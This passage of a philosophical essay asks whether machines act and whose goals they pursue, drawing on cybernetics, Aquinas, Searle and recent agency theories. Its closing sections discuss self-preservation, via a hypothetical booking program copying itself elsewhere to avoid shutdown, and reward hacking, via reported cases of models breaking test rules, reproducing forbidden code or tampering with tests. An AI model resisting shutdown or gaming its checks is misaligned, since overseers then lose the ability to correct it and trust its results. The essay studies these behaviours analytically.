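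Tugby shows that the repair can also fail in the opposite way. Suppose the cat's owner would produce some salmon as soon as a mouse appeared, and the cat would lose interest in the mouse. The cat is still waiting for a mouse, but it would not catch one if one came out. Adding "unless something interferes" makes the claim trivial if "interferes" just means "stops the cat from catching the mouse", and a complete list of possible interferences would never end. Tugby doubts that any such analysis will succeed, and suggests that being directed at a goal may be a real property of a system that explains what the system would do, rather than a summary of what it would do.

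Experiments can identify a machine's goal even when its usual results suggest a different one. Tugby discusses a bird of prey that regularly wounds its victims when it means to kill them, so its behaviour suggests the wrong goal. Similarly, the device in the draughty room regularly brings the room to 18 when its corrections are directed at 20. A few experiments were enough to identify the right goal, because the device controls only one quantity and never changes its goal. A cat's goal is harder to identify, because a cat wants many things and may change its mind while we are testing it, but this doesn't show that it has no goal.

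Experiments may also reveal a different goal from the one people had in mind. Yin argues in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior* that organisms are collections of negative feedback systems that control their own perceptual inputs. If we extend this idea to thermostats, a thermostat controls the reading at its sensor. A lit match held near the sensor will turn the heating off, however cold the room is. Similarly, a torpedo that steers by sound will follow a decoy that sounds like a ship.

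Taylor was therefore partly right. Experiments can establish that the torpedo is directed at a certain kind of noise, but not that it is directed at ships, if it responds the same way to a ship and a good decoy. When we say that its goal is to sink a ship, we are adding what the crew wants. But we can discover that it homes in on the noise without knowing anything about the crew.

Some later philosophers looked for the goal inside the system. Adams and Faber, whom Tugby cites, explored the idea that a goal-directed system contains a representation of its goal. This representation determines what the goal is, even if the system never reaches it. On this view, the cat represents a mouse and not a bowl of cream, so both of Scheffler's difficulties disappear. Tugby objects that it is hard to see how very simple systems could literally represent anything.

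A thermostat may have a goal simply because the position of its dial determines the temperature at which the heating goes off, whether or not we call that position a representation. This answer does not work for a cat hunting mice, because we would still have to explain what makes a state of its brain about mice. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) recognised purpose from behaviour alone, so looking inside the machine or animal also means giving up that method. Other philosophers appeal to history, and hold that a cat crouches in order to catch mice because natural selection favoured crouching for that result.

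### Directed movement and action

Feedback can direct a system's movement at a goal, and this directedness is a fact about the system that experiments can confirm, but it does not by itself make the movement an action. The human body, for example, keeps its temperature close to 37 degrees in hot and cold weather, and shivers when it gets too cold. This behaviour is plastic and persistent, and negative feedback controls it, but it is not something the person does, any more than widening her pupils is.

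Action doesn't seem to require feedback during the movement either. The snake gets none once its strike has begun, but it still strikes the frog. If the strike counts as the end of a longer guided movement, like the frog's, then it is an action because of its place in the activity of the whole snake, which an account of feedback does not describe.

Rosenblueth and colleagues were classifying behaviour, and they treated a whole animal, an amoeba and a steering mechanism alike. They did not claim to have found what distinguishes action from other behaviour. But in their own description of voluntary action, a person who drinks selects a purpose, and the movements follow. A thermostat keeps to 20 degrees because somebody else selected that goal by turning the dial, and feedback explains how the device keeps to it.

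Perry had set a stricter standard. According to Nahas, he doubted that merely restoring a balance, as a thermostat does, involves means and ends. He looked instead to animals that learn by trial and error. Such an animal has a lasting tendency that determines what counts as success, and it acquires behaviours because they lead to that success. Perry thought that only behaviour acquired in this way could properly be called a means.

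The device with *k* = 2.5 shows what he had in mind. Left alone, it would heat and cool the room more and more violently until something broke. A better device could record the swings, detect that they were growing, and reduce *k* until the temperature settled. It would then be changing its method of reaching the goal because the old one had failed, and engineers do build controllers that adjust themselves like this. Such a device comes closer to Perry's animal than any thermostat does, but it would still steer the room towards 20 degrees because somebody else had set the dial there.

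## Movements that serve goals set by others

Most machines, like the thermostat with its dial, move to serve goals that people set. Their movements have extended purposefulness, which means that they serve the goals of someone else, such as a designer, owner or user.

A movement serves a goal only if it happens for the sake of that goal. A gust of wind that blows a man's lost hat back to him gives him what he wants, but it doesn't serve his goal, because nobody made or used the gust for that purpose. A torpedo fired to sink a ship serves that goal even if it misses. The mover may also have a goal of its own. A bidder who raises her arm for a client on the telephone serves the client's goal as well as her own goal of earning a fee.

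### A stone, a clock and a torpedo

Things that serve a goal set by someone else differ in how much they contribute to reaching it. When a boy throws a stone at an apple, the stone's flight serves his goal, but no part of the stone is there to help it hit the apple. It would fly just as well if a horse accidentally kicked it up.

A clock contributes more to the goal it serves than a stone thrown at an apple does. Its makers shaped and arranged its parts to keep time, so we can call it a bad clock if it loses ten minutes a day, though we wouldn't fault a stone for missing the apple. But the clock does not pursue the goal of keeping time, because nothing in it responds when it shows the wrong time.

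The torpedo pursues a purpose that people gave it, because it keeps correcting its course. But the goal it pursues, to reach the source of a certain kind of noise, is narrower than the goal it serves, to sink a ship.

### Aquinas's arrow

In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas asked whether only beings with reason act for an end, in the article *Whether it is proper to the rational nature to act for an end*. He answered that everything that acts does so for an end, because a thing with no tendency towards a particular effect would not do one thing rather than another. But he distinguished two ways of tending to an end. A human being knows what an end is and can direct himself to it, while an arrow flies to its mark because an archer directs it there.

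In the chapter *That every Agent acts to some End*, Aquinas remarks that the target is the end of both the archer and the arrow's path. The archer and the arrow therefore share an end, and they differ in that the archer directs the arrow.

Aquinas also used the arrow in the last of his five arguments for the existence of God, which *Notes on Finality in Aquinas's Fifth Way* (Weigel, 2024) sets out. He argued that natural bodies without intelligence nearly always behave in the same way and so achieve what is best, which they must do by some tendency and not by chance. But a thing without intelligence has no such tendency unless something intelligent directs it, so an intelligent being directs all natural things. Biologists can now reject the claim that an intelligent director is needed, because natural selection explains why bacteria swim towards food although nobody aimed them. The claim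 is much more plausible for machines, which people design and aim.

In Aquinas's view, a dog may see the bone it is after, but it does not understand the bone as an end, so God directs the dog much as the archer directs the arrow. The comparison with the arrow therefore does not show that machines differ from animals. Aquinas still called things without reason agents, and denied only that they direct themselves.

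The arrow is a poor model for a torpedo because the archer has finished aiming by the time the arrow leaves the bow, whereas most of the torpedo's steering happens after launch. Yin complains that Aquinas and modern scientists both assumed that one kind of guidance, by purposes or by physical laws, must explain everything that moves. A stone and a pigeon of the same mass obey the same laws, but if someone lets go of both in mid-air, only the stone drops. The torpedo is more like the pigeon, since it steers itself after release.

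Another of Aquinas's ideas fits the torpedo better. He held that an instrument has one action because of its own form and another because of the power of whoever uses it. A saw cuts because its teeth are sharp, and it makes a bench because a carpenter guides it. We might say that following the noise is the torpedo's own action and that sinking an enemy ship is the crew's. But "action" here covers whatever a thing does because of its form, including what an acid does.

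### Borrowed meaning

The philosopher John Searle drew a contrast like Aquinas's, but about meaning. Philosophers call the property of being about something "intentionality", which is not the same as having an intention. Lavazza (2018) explains in *Human Beings and Robots* that thoughts have original intentionality, whereas written words and computer programs have only derived intentionality, which depends on someone to interpret them. Searle also described "as-if" intentionality, which a thing only seems to have, as when a river is said to be "trying" to reach the sea.

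In Searle's best-known argument, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a manual in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He follows the manual to put together answers that make sense to them, but he doesn't understand the questions or the answers. Searle concluded that a computer, which also just follows rules for handling symbols, doesn't understand them either. The most common objection is that the whole system of man, manual and boxes might understand Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorise the manual and would still not understand Chinese.

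Whoever is right about that, the man in the room acts. He looks up symbols and hands them out on purpose, although only other people understand what the symbols mean and why anyone wants them. A critic can reply that the man acts only because he has an aim he understands, to follow the manual, and that a computer lacks even that aim.

Wong compares the view that machine agency depends on human agency with Searle's derived intentionality, and replies that a machine whose agency depends on ours can still act. This reply needs a little more argument, because something derived may or may not be the real thing. A shopping list gets its meaning from the person who wrote it and really does mean "eggs", whereas a painted fire owes its appearance to real fires but does not burn.

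One way to decide is to ask what would remain if the people were gone. If nobody could read any more, the shopping list would just be marks on paper. The clock's hands would go on turning but would no longer tell anyone the time. The torpedo, however, would still turn after the ship even if the whole crew died a minute after firing it. Its goal came from other people but no longer depends on them, so the comparison with words does not show that the torpedo only appears to be directed at something.

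### Acting through a machine

When the booking program pays for a seat to Lisbon, the simplest account is that the traveller booked the flight and the program was her tool. People act through devices that correct themselves. A driver who sets her cruise control to 100 kilometres an hour leaves the accelerator to a feedback mechanism, but she is still the one keeping to the speed limit, and she can brake at any moment.

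Noller (2024), in *Extended human agency*, defends a subtler version of this account. He rejects both the view that AI is just a tool and the view that it is like a human being. He looks at the process in which human purposes and the machine's workings combine, rather than asking whether the machine is a subject or an object. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that thinking can extend beyond the head into the things people think with. Noller applies their idea to action and concludes that AI extends human agency.

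Noller's argument depends on where purposes come from. He takes intelligence to be the capacity to realise purposes, and calls it autonomous if a thing gives itself the purpose and heteronomous if the purpose comes from elsewhere. In his view, AI is always heteronomous because autonomous human beings have to start it. Human purposes also enter through the algorithms, which are methods for achieving a given purpose, and through the training data, because people wrote the texts for purposes of their own. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence. Thinging with thinging things* (2024) makes a similar point about the data, and adds that reinforcement learning, often with human feedback, keeps a system's output within the bounds of human goals and values.

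The claim about data is true, but it attributes agency to too many people. A woman who once reviewed a Lisbon hotel online may have helped to train the model, yet she did not book this flight. The traveller's request more plausibly matters. But the traveller could have phoned a human travel agent with the same request. Her purpose would have started that process too, and the travel agent would still have made the booking. Giving someone or something a purpose, then, does not make everything that follows one's own action. Noller can answer that the travel agent can set purposes for himself and the program cannot. This difference may be important, but in this case both took their purpose from the traveller.

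Another difficulty is that the person may have decided very little. *Generative midtended cognition* observes that the standard theory requires the agent to have the desire and the action in mind already, and argues that this leaves little room for cases where a program suggests words to someone who is writing. The traveller wanted a cheap flight on Friday, but she did not choose the airline or think of changing planes in Madrid. The more of these details the program supplies, the less the booking seems to carry out a decision she had already made.

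The tool account is most convincing when the person still guides the movement in Frankfurt's sense, as the driver with the cruise control does. If the torpedo has no link to the submarine once it is running, nobody on board is steering it, although firing it was the crew's action and sinking the ship perhaps was too.

### Acting on behalf of someone

Ågerfalk (2020), in *Artificial intelligence as digital agency*, used the term "digital agency" for the view that machines themselves act, autonomously but on behalf of people and institutions. At a workshop described in *Artificial Intelligence in Information Systems* (Ågerfalk, Conboy and colleagues, 2022), he argued that researchers should see information systems as digital agents rather than passive media, and stop assuming that agency is necessarily human. His reasons were that these systems now learn from large amounts of data, change their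 behaviour as a result, and operate among other software, sensors and people. He thought this view would help with questions such as who is responsible for automated actions and what social relationships these systems create.

A telephone is a passive medium, since it carries the traveller's words to the airline. The booking program compares fares and picks one, so the airline receives an order that the traveller never gave in those terms. Ågerfalk is right that the program does more than pass on a message. But changing what is passed on is not enough to make something an agent, since a sieve does that too and nobody thinks a sieve is an agent.

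Saying that a booking program acts "on behalf of" a traveller doesn't settle the matter either, because it assumes that the program acts. A solicitor who signs a contract for a client acts on the client's behalf, since the solicitor does the signing even though the contract binds the client. Nobody would say that the solicitor's pen signs on the client's behalf. We have to know whether the program is more like the solicitor or the pen before we can say that it acts for the traveller.

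People seem to judge such programs more as they judge solicitors than pens. According to *Reinterpreting agency theory in the era of artificial intelligence*, users who delegate a task to an AI system judge it not only by how fast or how well it did the job, but also by whether it kept to the goals, constraints and permissions they authorised. A traveller may be furious about a very cheap flight if the program charged it to her employer's credit card. She could make the same complaint about a human assistant, but hardly about a pen. This is evidence of how people treat these programs, but they could be wrong to treat them that way.

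### Pursuing goals without answering for them

In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa also accepts that AI systems can be agents, but she argues that the goals they pursue belong to people and that only people are morally responsible for the results.

Popa takes her standard for agency from Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues. A minimal agent is distinguishable from its surroundings, does something in them by itself, and does it according to a goal or norm. It does not need mental representations. Popa thinks that advanced learning systems can meet this standard and can set themselves sub-goals to reach the goals people gave them. She contrasts them with a hammer, whose shape is obviously connected with its use. A learning system's behaviour results from a longer chain of causes that people do not fully understand, so they need to know what the system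 is for to explain what it does.

One of Popa's examples is a program that monitors a user's mental health. When the user's answers are ambiguous, the program overestimates the risk of self-harm and advises accordingly. This is sensible because the designers wanted people to seek help. The workings of the software alone do not explain why it is sensible. Popa holds that the same would be true of artificial organisms, even if they could reproduce. They would have offspring because researchers had found this cheaper than building each generation from scratch. Animals, by contrast, have goals such as survival and reproduction that no research programme set for them.

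Popa's main concern is what Andreas Matthias called the responsibility gap. If a machine learns from its surroundings, its programmers can no longer control or predict everything it does, so nobody may seem responsible when it causes harm. Popa replies that the gap appears only if we ignore the human goals and norms behind the machine. Suppose a robot toy learns to race around a flat and injures a child by running into them. The toy was entertaining the child, as its makers intended, but it broke a safety norm that they should have considered when designing and testing it. The makers are therefore responsible, as is any institution that approved the toy.

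This is a sensible way to trace responsibility, but who set a machine's goals does not explain why the machine itself is not to blame. An accountant who falsifies the books because her employer wants to pay less tax is serving her employer's goal, and she is still responsible for the fraud. The toy must be blameless for some other reason, probably that it cannot understand why injuring a child is wrong. Popa's conclusion may well be correct for that reason, whoever set the goals.

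Her view also doesn't support the claim that a machine does not act because it only does what we built it to do. She agrees that we set its goals but concludes that it is still a minimal agent.

### Soldiers, employees and trained dogs

A movement can be the mover's own action even when someone else sets its goal, though some people assume otherwise. Taxi drivers take their destinations from their passengers and still do the driving. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, point out that a passenger in a driverless taxi also chooses the destination, and that such taxis would be of little use if the passenger had to specify every action on the way. At present, people set most of the final goals of AI agents and leave them to form sub-goals and carry out plans. Chai and Railton regard this as a fact about current systems that does not follow from the idea of agency. They would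 grant some claim to agency even to a robotic vacuum cleaner that maps a room and checks the floor for dust. Its task explains its behaviour, whereas a speck of dust might follow the same path because of draughts.

The human driver and the driverless taxi both got the destination from the passenger, so the source of the goal can't be what distinguishes them. Examples of other people who serve someone else's goals suggest what the difference could be.

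Suppose a sergeant orders a soldier to dig a trench without telling him that its purpose is to mislead the enemy. Aquinas wrote that a man who acts at another's command need not know the purpose of his act, and that the same is true of creatures without reason. But the soldier knows that he is digging a trench and intends to dig it. He has adopted the sergeant's order as a goal, so he will fetch a pick if he hits rock. He also obeys for purposes of his own, such as staying out of military prison, and he can refuse, even if he would be punished severely.

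Adopting a goal is more than following instructions. Employees in a dispute sometimes work to rule, doing exactly what their contracts require and nothing more. They still carry out their employer's instructions, and everything they do at work is still an action, but they no longer share the employer's goal of making the business succeed. A thermostat cannot stop sharing a goal in this way, because it has no attitude to the comfort of the people in the room.

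A dog that fetches a duck for a hunter doesn't know that the duck is for the hunter's dinner. The dog probably isn't aware of any reasons as reasons, so its fetching is an example of Butterfill's unreflective kind of purposive action, whereas the soldier can act because he recognises a reason. The dog may disobey, but it cannot object to the hunt on principle. To train it, the hunter had to use something it already wanted, such as food or praise. Yin considers the chief difference between organisms and the control systems people have built so far to be that a user sets a thermostat's goal directly, while people can usually influence an animal's goals only indirectly, for example by depriving it of something it needs.

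Yin allows that someone who understood an animal's nervous system well enough could influence its goals by manipulating that system. Suppose a scientist does this to make a dog want to fetch ducks. The dog runs to the lake, searches the reeds and comes back with a duck. It seems natural to say that the dog fetched the duck, although the scientist gave it the goal almost as directly as people set a thermostat. If the scientist had worked the dog's legs by remote control, as the boy works the spider's with strings, we would say that the scientist had moved the dog. An animal's movements are not its actions when someone else controls them, but they still seem to be its actions when someone else has only given it the goal.

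The ability to refuse is also less important than it looks. In Frankfurt's example of the hidden intervener, a man who does something by his own choice still acts, although he could not have held back. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* defines free will as the ability to select from alternatives one has assembled for oneself, without interference from other agents. By this definition, a soldier whose sergeant is standing over him may have no free will, but his digging is still an action. Refusing is good evidence that someone has other goals to weigh against the order, and those goals may be what the torpedo lacks.

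A critic can therefore revise the assumption and say that a thing does not act if *all* its goals come from others. The soldier, the employee and the dog don't refute this, because they also have goals of their own, such as getting food. But they don't support it much either. The imaginary dog's other wants played no part in fetching the duck, so the critic has to explain why the dog must have them for the fetching to be an action. Perhaps a dog without any wants of its own would not be an agent at all, and the scientist would have no agent to give a goal to. This returns us to Wong's problem of agenthood, and the answer depends on what makes a goal a thing's own.

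Extended purposefulness, then, is not a kind of action, since a thrown stone's flight has it and the stone does not act. It also does not by itself justify crediting the action to someone else instead of the mover. We say that Caesar built a bridge over the Rhine by giving orders, but his soldiers built it too. When a movement serves a goal set by someone else, that person has usually done something, such as aiming the arrow, firing the torpedo or typing the request for a flight. That does not settle whether the thing that then pursued the goal was also acting.

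## What would make a goal the machine's own

The soldier, the employee and the trained dog all have goals besides the ones other people gave them, but machines may not. To find out, we need a criterion for when a goal belongs to a system and not only to those who made or use it. Philosophers and cognitive scientists have looked at how a system keeps itself going, how it learned to behave as it does, and whether it contains a representation of the goal. One could also require that the system be able to give the goal up. Whether even a thermostat or a bacterium has a goal of its own depends on which criterion we use.

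### Goals that keep a system going

A bacterium that stops finding food dies, whereas a thermostat is unharmed if it lets the room freeze. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) built a theory of agency on this difference in *Defining Agency*. Popa took from them her description of a minimal agent as something that is distinct from its surroundings, does something by itself and follows a goal or norm. They also asked what could make a system meet these conditions when nobody is observing it.

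A living cell separates itself from its surroundings by building its own membrane, whereas a desk, a lamp and a computer form a workplace only because someone finds it useful to group them. According to Barandiaran and colleagues, people usually call a robot an agent only because its parts move together and the whole does something a designer or observer finds useful.

Like the soaring bird, a system can do something by itself without supplying the energy. Barandiaran and colleagues describe the relation between an agent and its surroundings with three equations. In slightly simplified notation, they are:

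*dS/dt = F(S, E, Q)*

*dE/dt = G(S, E, Q)*

*Δp = H(S)*

*S* is the state of the agent, *E* the state of its surroundings, and *Q* the set of conditions under which they interact. The equations for *S* and *E* have the same form. The equation for *p* distinguishes the agent from its surroundings, because in it the agent changes *p*, one part of *Q*, for a limited time. Someone who dives off a cliff falls under the same gravity as someone who slips, but the diver's own muscles took her from standing on solid ground to falling.

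A Parkinson's tremor also comes from the person's own body, yet it is not an action. According to Barandiaran and colleagues, this is because the tremor is not subject to any norm that the body generates. In their view, such norms come from what a system needs to survive, and an agent regulates its interactions with its surroundings "according to the norms established by its own viability conditions". Each process in such a system depends on others and would run down without them, so some surroundings are good for the system and others bad, whatever an observer may think.

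A bacterium meets this definition because swimming towards food keeps its metabolism running, and its metabolism maintains the parts that make it swim. A thermostat does not, because keeping the room at 20 degrees does nothing to keep the thermostat itself going. A program that plays video games does not meet it either, because it can lose every game without being harmed.

Barandiaran and colleagues hold that being alive is enough for agency but not necessary, so a machine could in principle be an agent. A robotic vacuum cleaner that drives to its charger seems to come close. Its motors and planning program need the battery, and the battery runs down unless they take the robot to the charger. But the robot can sit in a cupboard with a flat battery for a year and work again once recharged, whereas a starved bacterium breaks down irreversibly.

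If that is the difference that matters, only a fragile thing can have goals of its own, which is hard to accept. Suppose a woman is learning Portuguese and a miracle makes her invulnerable. Her survival no longer depends on anything she does, but learning Portuguese is still her own goal.

In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama offer a way to deal with such cases by applying the idea of self-maintenance to habits as well as bodies. Each time a person follows a habit, she strengthens the connections that make her likely to follow it again. They say a single habit is more like a parasite than a subject, but a person has a web of habits that support one another. What she does can strengthen or damage this web even when her life is not at stake. The woman's Portuguese might affect her friendships, her reading and her plans for the summer in this way.

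This account also allows for mistakes. Babies who have found a toy in one place several times often reach there again, even after watching someone hide it somewhere else. Barandiaran and Rama argue that the baby has a goal, and that the mistake comes from poor coordination between its goals and its habits of reaching.

Training a neural network looks a little like forming a habit, because it strengthens the connections that led to success. But an outside procedure strengthens them, and in many systems the connections stay fixed once the system is in use. The game-playing program does not maintain its habits by playing, so by this criterion it has no goals of its own.

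### Goals that come from learning

Natural selection can give a thing a function without anyone intending it. Hearts exist because earlier hearts pumped blood, so pumping blood is their function, but hearts have no goals. Patrick Butlin argues in the *Croatian Journal of Philosophy* (2022) that learning can give functions to parts of a machine in much the same way, and that a certain kind of learning also gives goals to the machine as a whole.

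Butlin starts from a theory by the philosopher Fred Dretske. A bird that pecks at a red pellet and finds it tasty will learn to peck at red pellets. Its visual system could already register them, and learning connected this visual state to pecking *because* the state coincided with red pellets. For Dretske, that makes the pecking an action. Butlin objects that by this theory AlexNet, a program that sorts images into 1,000 categories, is also an agent. During training, AlexNet classifies an image, and an algorithm then uses the correct label to adjust its connections. It learns to label pictures of pandas as pandas much as the bird learns to peck at red pellets, but it does not seem to pursue anything.

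In Butlin's view, AlexNet lacks a goal because its answers make no difference to what it sees next. A program that learns by reinforcement is in a different position. Nobody gives it the correct answer. After each move it receives a number, the reward, and its move also affects the situation it faces next. It therefore has to learn which moves lead to later rewards. One standard method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate of how much reward will follow from each move and corrects it by this error:

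*error = reward + γ × (best estimate in the next situation) − present estimate*

The factor γ makes later rewards count for slightly less. Suppose a robot can pick up a crumb, which earns 1 point and ends the round. It can also open a door, which earns no points but leads to a pile of dust worth 10. All its estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and the robot changes each estimate by half the error.

The first time the robot opens the door, the error is 0, so it learns nothing about the door. When it then collects the dust, the error is 10 and its estimate for collecting dust rises to 5. The next time it opens the door, the error is 0.9 × 5, or 4.5, and its estimate for the door rises to 2.25. The crumb can never be worth more than 1, so after two rounds the robot favours opening the door. Opening the door has never earned a point in itself, but the robot opens it because doing so lets it collect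 the dust.

For Butlin, a system has goals if it learned to produce its outputs because they contribute to later success. DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the score, therefore has goals, and it keeps them even if engineers stop its learning once it plays well enough. A thermostat has none because it does not learn. *E. coli* does not seem to qualify either. It inherits a way of swimming whose function comes from natural selection, but no individual bacterium learned to swim that way because of the results.

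Engineers could record what DQN does in every situation and train a second program to copy it, using the recorded moves as the correct answers, as in AlexNet's training. Butlin holds that the copy would have no goals, because its own learning never depended on what its moves led to. Yet both programs would respond to an obstacle in the same way. His criterion may therefore explain how a system came to have a goal better than it explains what having one is.

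### Goals inside the system

In *Purposiveness of Human Behavior*, the psychologist Castelfranchi (2022) distinguishes goals from functions without appealing to history. A goal is a state that the system represents and compares with the world. If the two do not match, the system looks for an action that will bring them closer. A function is an effect that explains why a behaviour persists, even though the system does not represent that effect. Tools also have functions, because people make and use them for a purpose.

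The thermostat meets this criterion better than the bacterium does. Its dial setting serves as a represented goal, if anything so simple can represent a temperature. *E. coli* responds to whether the concentration of food is rising or falling, but apparently contains nothing that represents the food it is supposed to reach, so its swimming has only a function.

Castelfranchi also describes an intermediate case, in which a driver brakes automatically at a red light and expects the car to slow down. The light triggers the braking, and the habit grows stronger if the car slows as expected, but the driver did not start from a goal and search for a way to achieve it. DQN seems to fit this case, since it responds to each screen with the move that has the highest expected reward. A program that used a model of the game to search through possible moves would be closer to having a goal in Castelfranchi's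 sense.

What reinforces a behaviour also need not be its goal. Castelfranchi points out that people usually avoid unfairness because they want to be fair. Avoiding guilt may reinforce their honesty, but it is not normally their aim. Similarly, even if reward shaped a machine's behaviour, the machine may not be trying to get reward.

But a representation inside a system, which is Castelfranchi's criterion, shows only that a goal is at work there, not whose goal it is. Anyone can set the thermostat's goal by turning its dial. Castelfranchi himself says that people adopt many goals from outside, such as duties, and that these are goals just as much as desires are.

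### Giving a goal up

The woman learning Portuguese might stop because the lessons take too much time away from her children. A thermostat cannot give up its target in this way. Even the improved device that reduces its corrections when the temperature swings too violently changes only its method, and the target stays at 20 degrees.

Barandiaran and Rama come close to making this a requirement. They hold that goal-directed behaviour must be able to end in a meaningful way, for example by abandoning the goal coherently. A cat that gives up a chase when the bird flies off does this, but it still wants birds. Someone who revises a goal, by contrast, gives it up or changes it because of something else she cares about.

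DQN cannot revise its goals, because it has nothing else to weigh them against. Engineers train it on one game at a time, and it loses its ability to play that game when they train it on another. It never decides that a game isn't worth playing and drops it. The booking program can stop looking for a Friday flight if there are none, but stopping then is part of its task.

| | Thermostat | Bacterium | DQN |
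|---|---|---|---|
| Self-maintenance (Barandiaran and colleagues) | No: its survival does not depend on the room's temperature | Yes: swimming towards food keeps it alive | No: losing does it no harm |
| Learning from results (Butlin) | No: it does not learn | No: it inherits its way of swimming | Yes: it learned which moves lead to later reward |
| Represented goal (Castelfranchi) | Yes, if a dial setting can represent a temperature | No: its swimming has only a function | Doubtful: it has expectations of reward |
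| Revision | No | No | No |

### Evolution and upbringing

Something can have goals of its own even if those goals came from outside it. Human beings did not choose their first goals. Natural selection made them hungry and fond of their children, and their parents taught them to tell the truth and finish their homework. If an outside source were enough to disqualify a goal, nobody would have goals of their own. So the fact that engineers chose DQN's reward does not by itself show that its goals are not its own, though many people think it does.

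A defender of the distinction can answer that natural selection is not a person. When a machine sorts parcels, someone else wants them sorted, but natural selection does not want a woman to be fed when she eats. Popa relies on a similar contrast when she says that no research programme gave animals the goal of surviving.

This works for hunger but not for breeding or upbringing. Shepherds bred dogs to herd sheep for the shepherds' purposes, but a sheepdog that sets off round a flock is still plainly pursuing the sheep. Suppose a couple raise their daughter to love the violin because they want a famous musician in the family, and at thirty she practises every morning. Her parents planned this before she could walk and may still benefit from it, but the goal is now hers as well.

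Nahas argues that theories based on feedback failed because they overlooked that a goal must originate in an agent to whom we can ascribe it. If "originate" refers to the goal's first cause, the violinist's goal does not qualify. It makes more sense to ask what keeps the goal in place now. Barandiaran and colleagues say something similar about social norms. Such norms may come from outside, but the individual takes them on, succeeds or fails by them, and is affected by the result.

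The objection therefore does not defeat the self-maintenance criterion. The woman's hunger is her own because her body depends on food, whatever caused her to feel hungry. But the criterion covers too few goals unless it includes habits and ways of life, and if it does, what it excludes is less clear.

Butlin's criterion also survives the objection, though the objection weakens the case for requiring learning. A rat learns to press a lever for sugar only because natural selection made sugar rewarding to rats, so it can hardly matter that engineers decided what would be rewarding to DQN. But Butlin, following Dretske, requires learning partly so that an agent has some independence from the information that went into making it. If goals can come from outside, a spider that inherited its way of hunting may own its goals as much as a rat that learned. Learning from results therefore seems to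 be only one way of acquiring a goal of one's own.

Castelfranchi's criterion is unaffected because it never concerned where goals come from, but for the same reason it cannot distinguish a machine's own goal from a borrowed one. People can revise some of their goals in light of others, but they could not revise all of them at once, because they would have nothing left to revise them by. The woman gave up Portuguese for the sake of her children, for example, but she did not choose to care about her children. Being able to revise some goals gives people more control over their goals than a spider has, but it is too much to require of everything that has a goal of its own.

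A critic who says all of a machine's goals are borrowed must therefore explain what is missing in a machine that learned from the results of its own behaviour. The most promising answer is self-maintenance, which rules out DQN but not the violinist or the sheepdog.

### Useful steps that nobody asked for

The machines discussed so far have pursued what people set them to pursue, or something close to it. A machine that does something nobody wanted does not necessarily have a goal of its own. The heating device in the draughty room regularly brought the room to 18 degrees, which nobody wanted, but its goal was still 20.

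AI safety researchers have long expected advanced machines to pursue instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off, which help to achieve almost any other goal. *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) explains these goals with Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity. Wood has no tendency to become a bed, but if someone wants to make a bed from it, the bed must be stable and more or less flat. Similarly, if people give a machine a long-term goal, achieving it requires certain conditions, whether or not anyone thought of them.

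Suppose the traveller asks the booking program to watch fares for a month and buy when they are lowest. The program cannot do this if someone switches it off after a week. If it moved itself to another computer to avoid being switched off, the traveller would be alarmed, but her request would explain the move. Fourie insists that such behaviour is "not a malfunction". Other surprises are more accidental, as in Aristotle's example of a man who goes to the market for vegetables and happens to meet someone who owes him money. A program's training, a user's request and the state of a network may also combine in a way that nobody foresaw.

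On Fourie's account, a machine that preserves itself for the sake of a task is quite unlike a bacterium. The bacterium's swimming towards food serves to keep it alive, whereas the booking program stays switched on only as a means to buying a ticket. One could test this by cancelling the request. If the program then stopped protecting itself, its self-preservation would have been only a means to the task it was given. If it carried on, that would be evidence that its self-preservation was more than a means to that task.

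Fourie concludes that people can't eliminate instrumental goals like software bugs and should instead manage them, for example by giving machines shorter planning horizons. The argument shows that imposed ends can explain unwanted behaviour, but not that all of a machine's ends are imposed. Fourie assumes this from the start, because Aristotle held that artefacts have no inner source of their characteristic changes.

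### Cheating

Instrumental goals still serve the task. Machines depart further from what people set when they cheat by getting a good score without doing the task, which is known as reward hacking. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which publishes safety test results for leading AI models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the models' rates of cheating across 25 scenarios. The rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1%.

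Malfunction seems a poor explanation for most of this, because some models refer to a rule and then break it, whereas a glitch in a circuit involves no reference to rules. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the permitted scope of a test or does something the rules explicitly forbid. It did not prompt any of the models to cheat. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions to them.

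A case involving GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, is less clear. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular, in which researchers told the model not to output memorised code. The model repeatedly reproduced such code word for word and used it to reach correct answers. Irregular interprets this as reward hacking. But a model may not be able to tell reliably whether it is remembering code or working it out, so some of these violations may have been closer to mistakes.

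Gray Swan's explanation is that models often learn to cheat during training. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes a passage in which the company explains that a model rewarded whenever its work passes a check may learn to pass the check without doing the task. For example, a programmer who wants working software might reward a model whenever its code passes a set of tests. This reward expresses the programmer's goal badly, because the model can earn it by tampering with the tests instead of writing good code.

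On Butlin's theory, if tampering persisted because it earned reward, then training selected it for passing the tests. A model that tampers successfully is therefore working correctly by the standard of its own learning, even though it has failed by the programmer's. Whether the behaviour is a malfunction depends on which standard we apply. The programmer also doesn't have the goal of passing the tests by any means, so the model's goal is not borrowed as straightforwardly as the torpedo's.

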